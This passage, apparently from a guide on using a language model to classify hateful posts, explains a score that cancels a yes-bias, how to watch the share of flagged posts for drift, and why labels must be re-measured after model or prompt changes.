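combined score = ½ × [log-odds of yes to "hateful?" − log-odds of yes to "free of hate?"]

A constant bias towards yes adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels out. None of the trials above used this correction, so it needs to be tested on labelled data like any other.

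Once the classifier is running, the share of posts it flags is an easy warning sign to monitor. With a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 2% and a base rate of 5% hateful posts, the model should flag about 5.9% of posts. If it starts to flag 12%, either hateful posts have become more common or the false positive rate has risen, and people need to label a fresh sample to find out which.

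A new measurement is needed after any change to the model, the prompt, the examples in it or the answer words, because *RBCorr*'s corrections seldom still worked after such a change. A company can also update a model without changing its name, so users should request a fixed version where one exists. Even a fixed version may give slightly different labels when a request is repeated. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same requests twice to a fixed version of Jev, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, almost all of them on items where its confidence was low.
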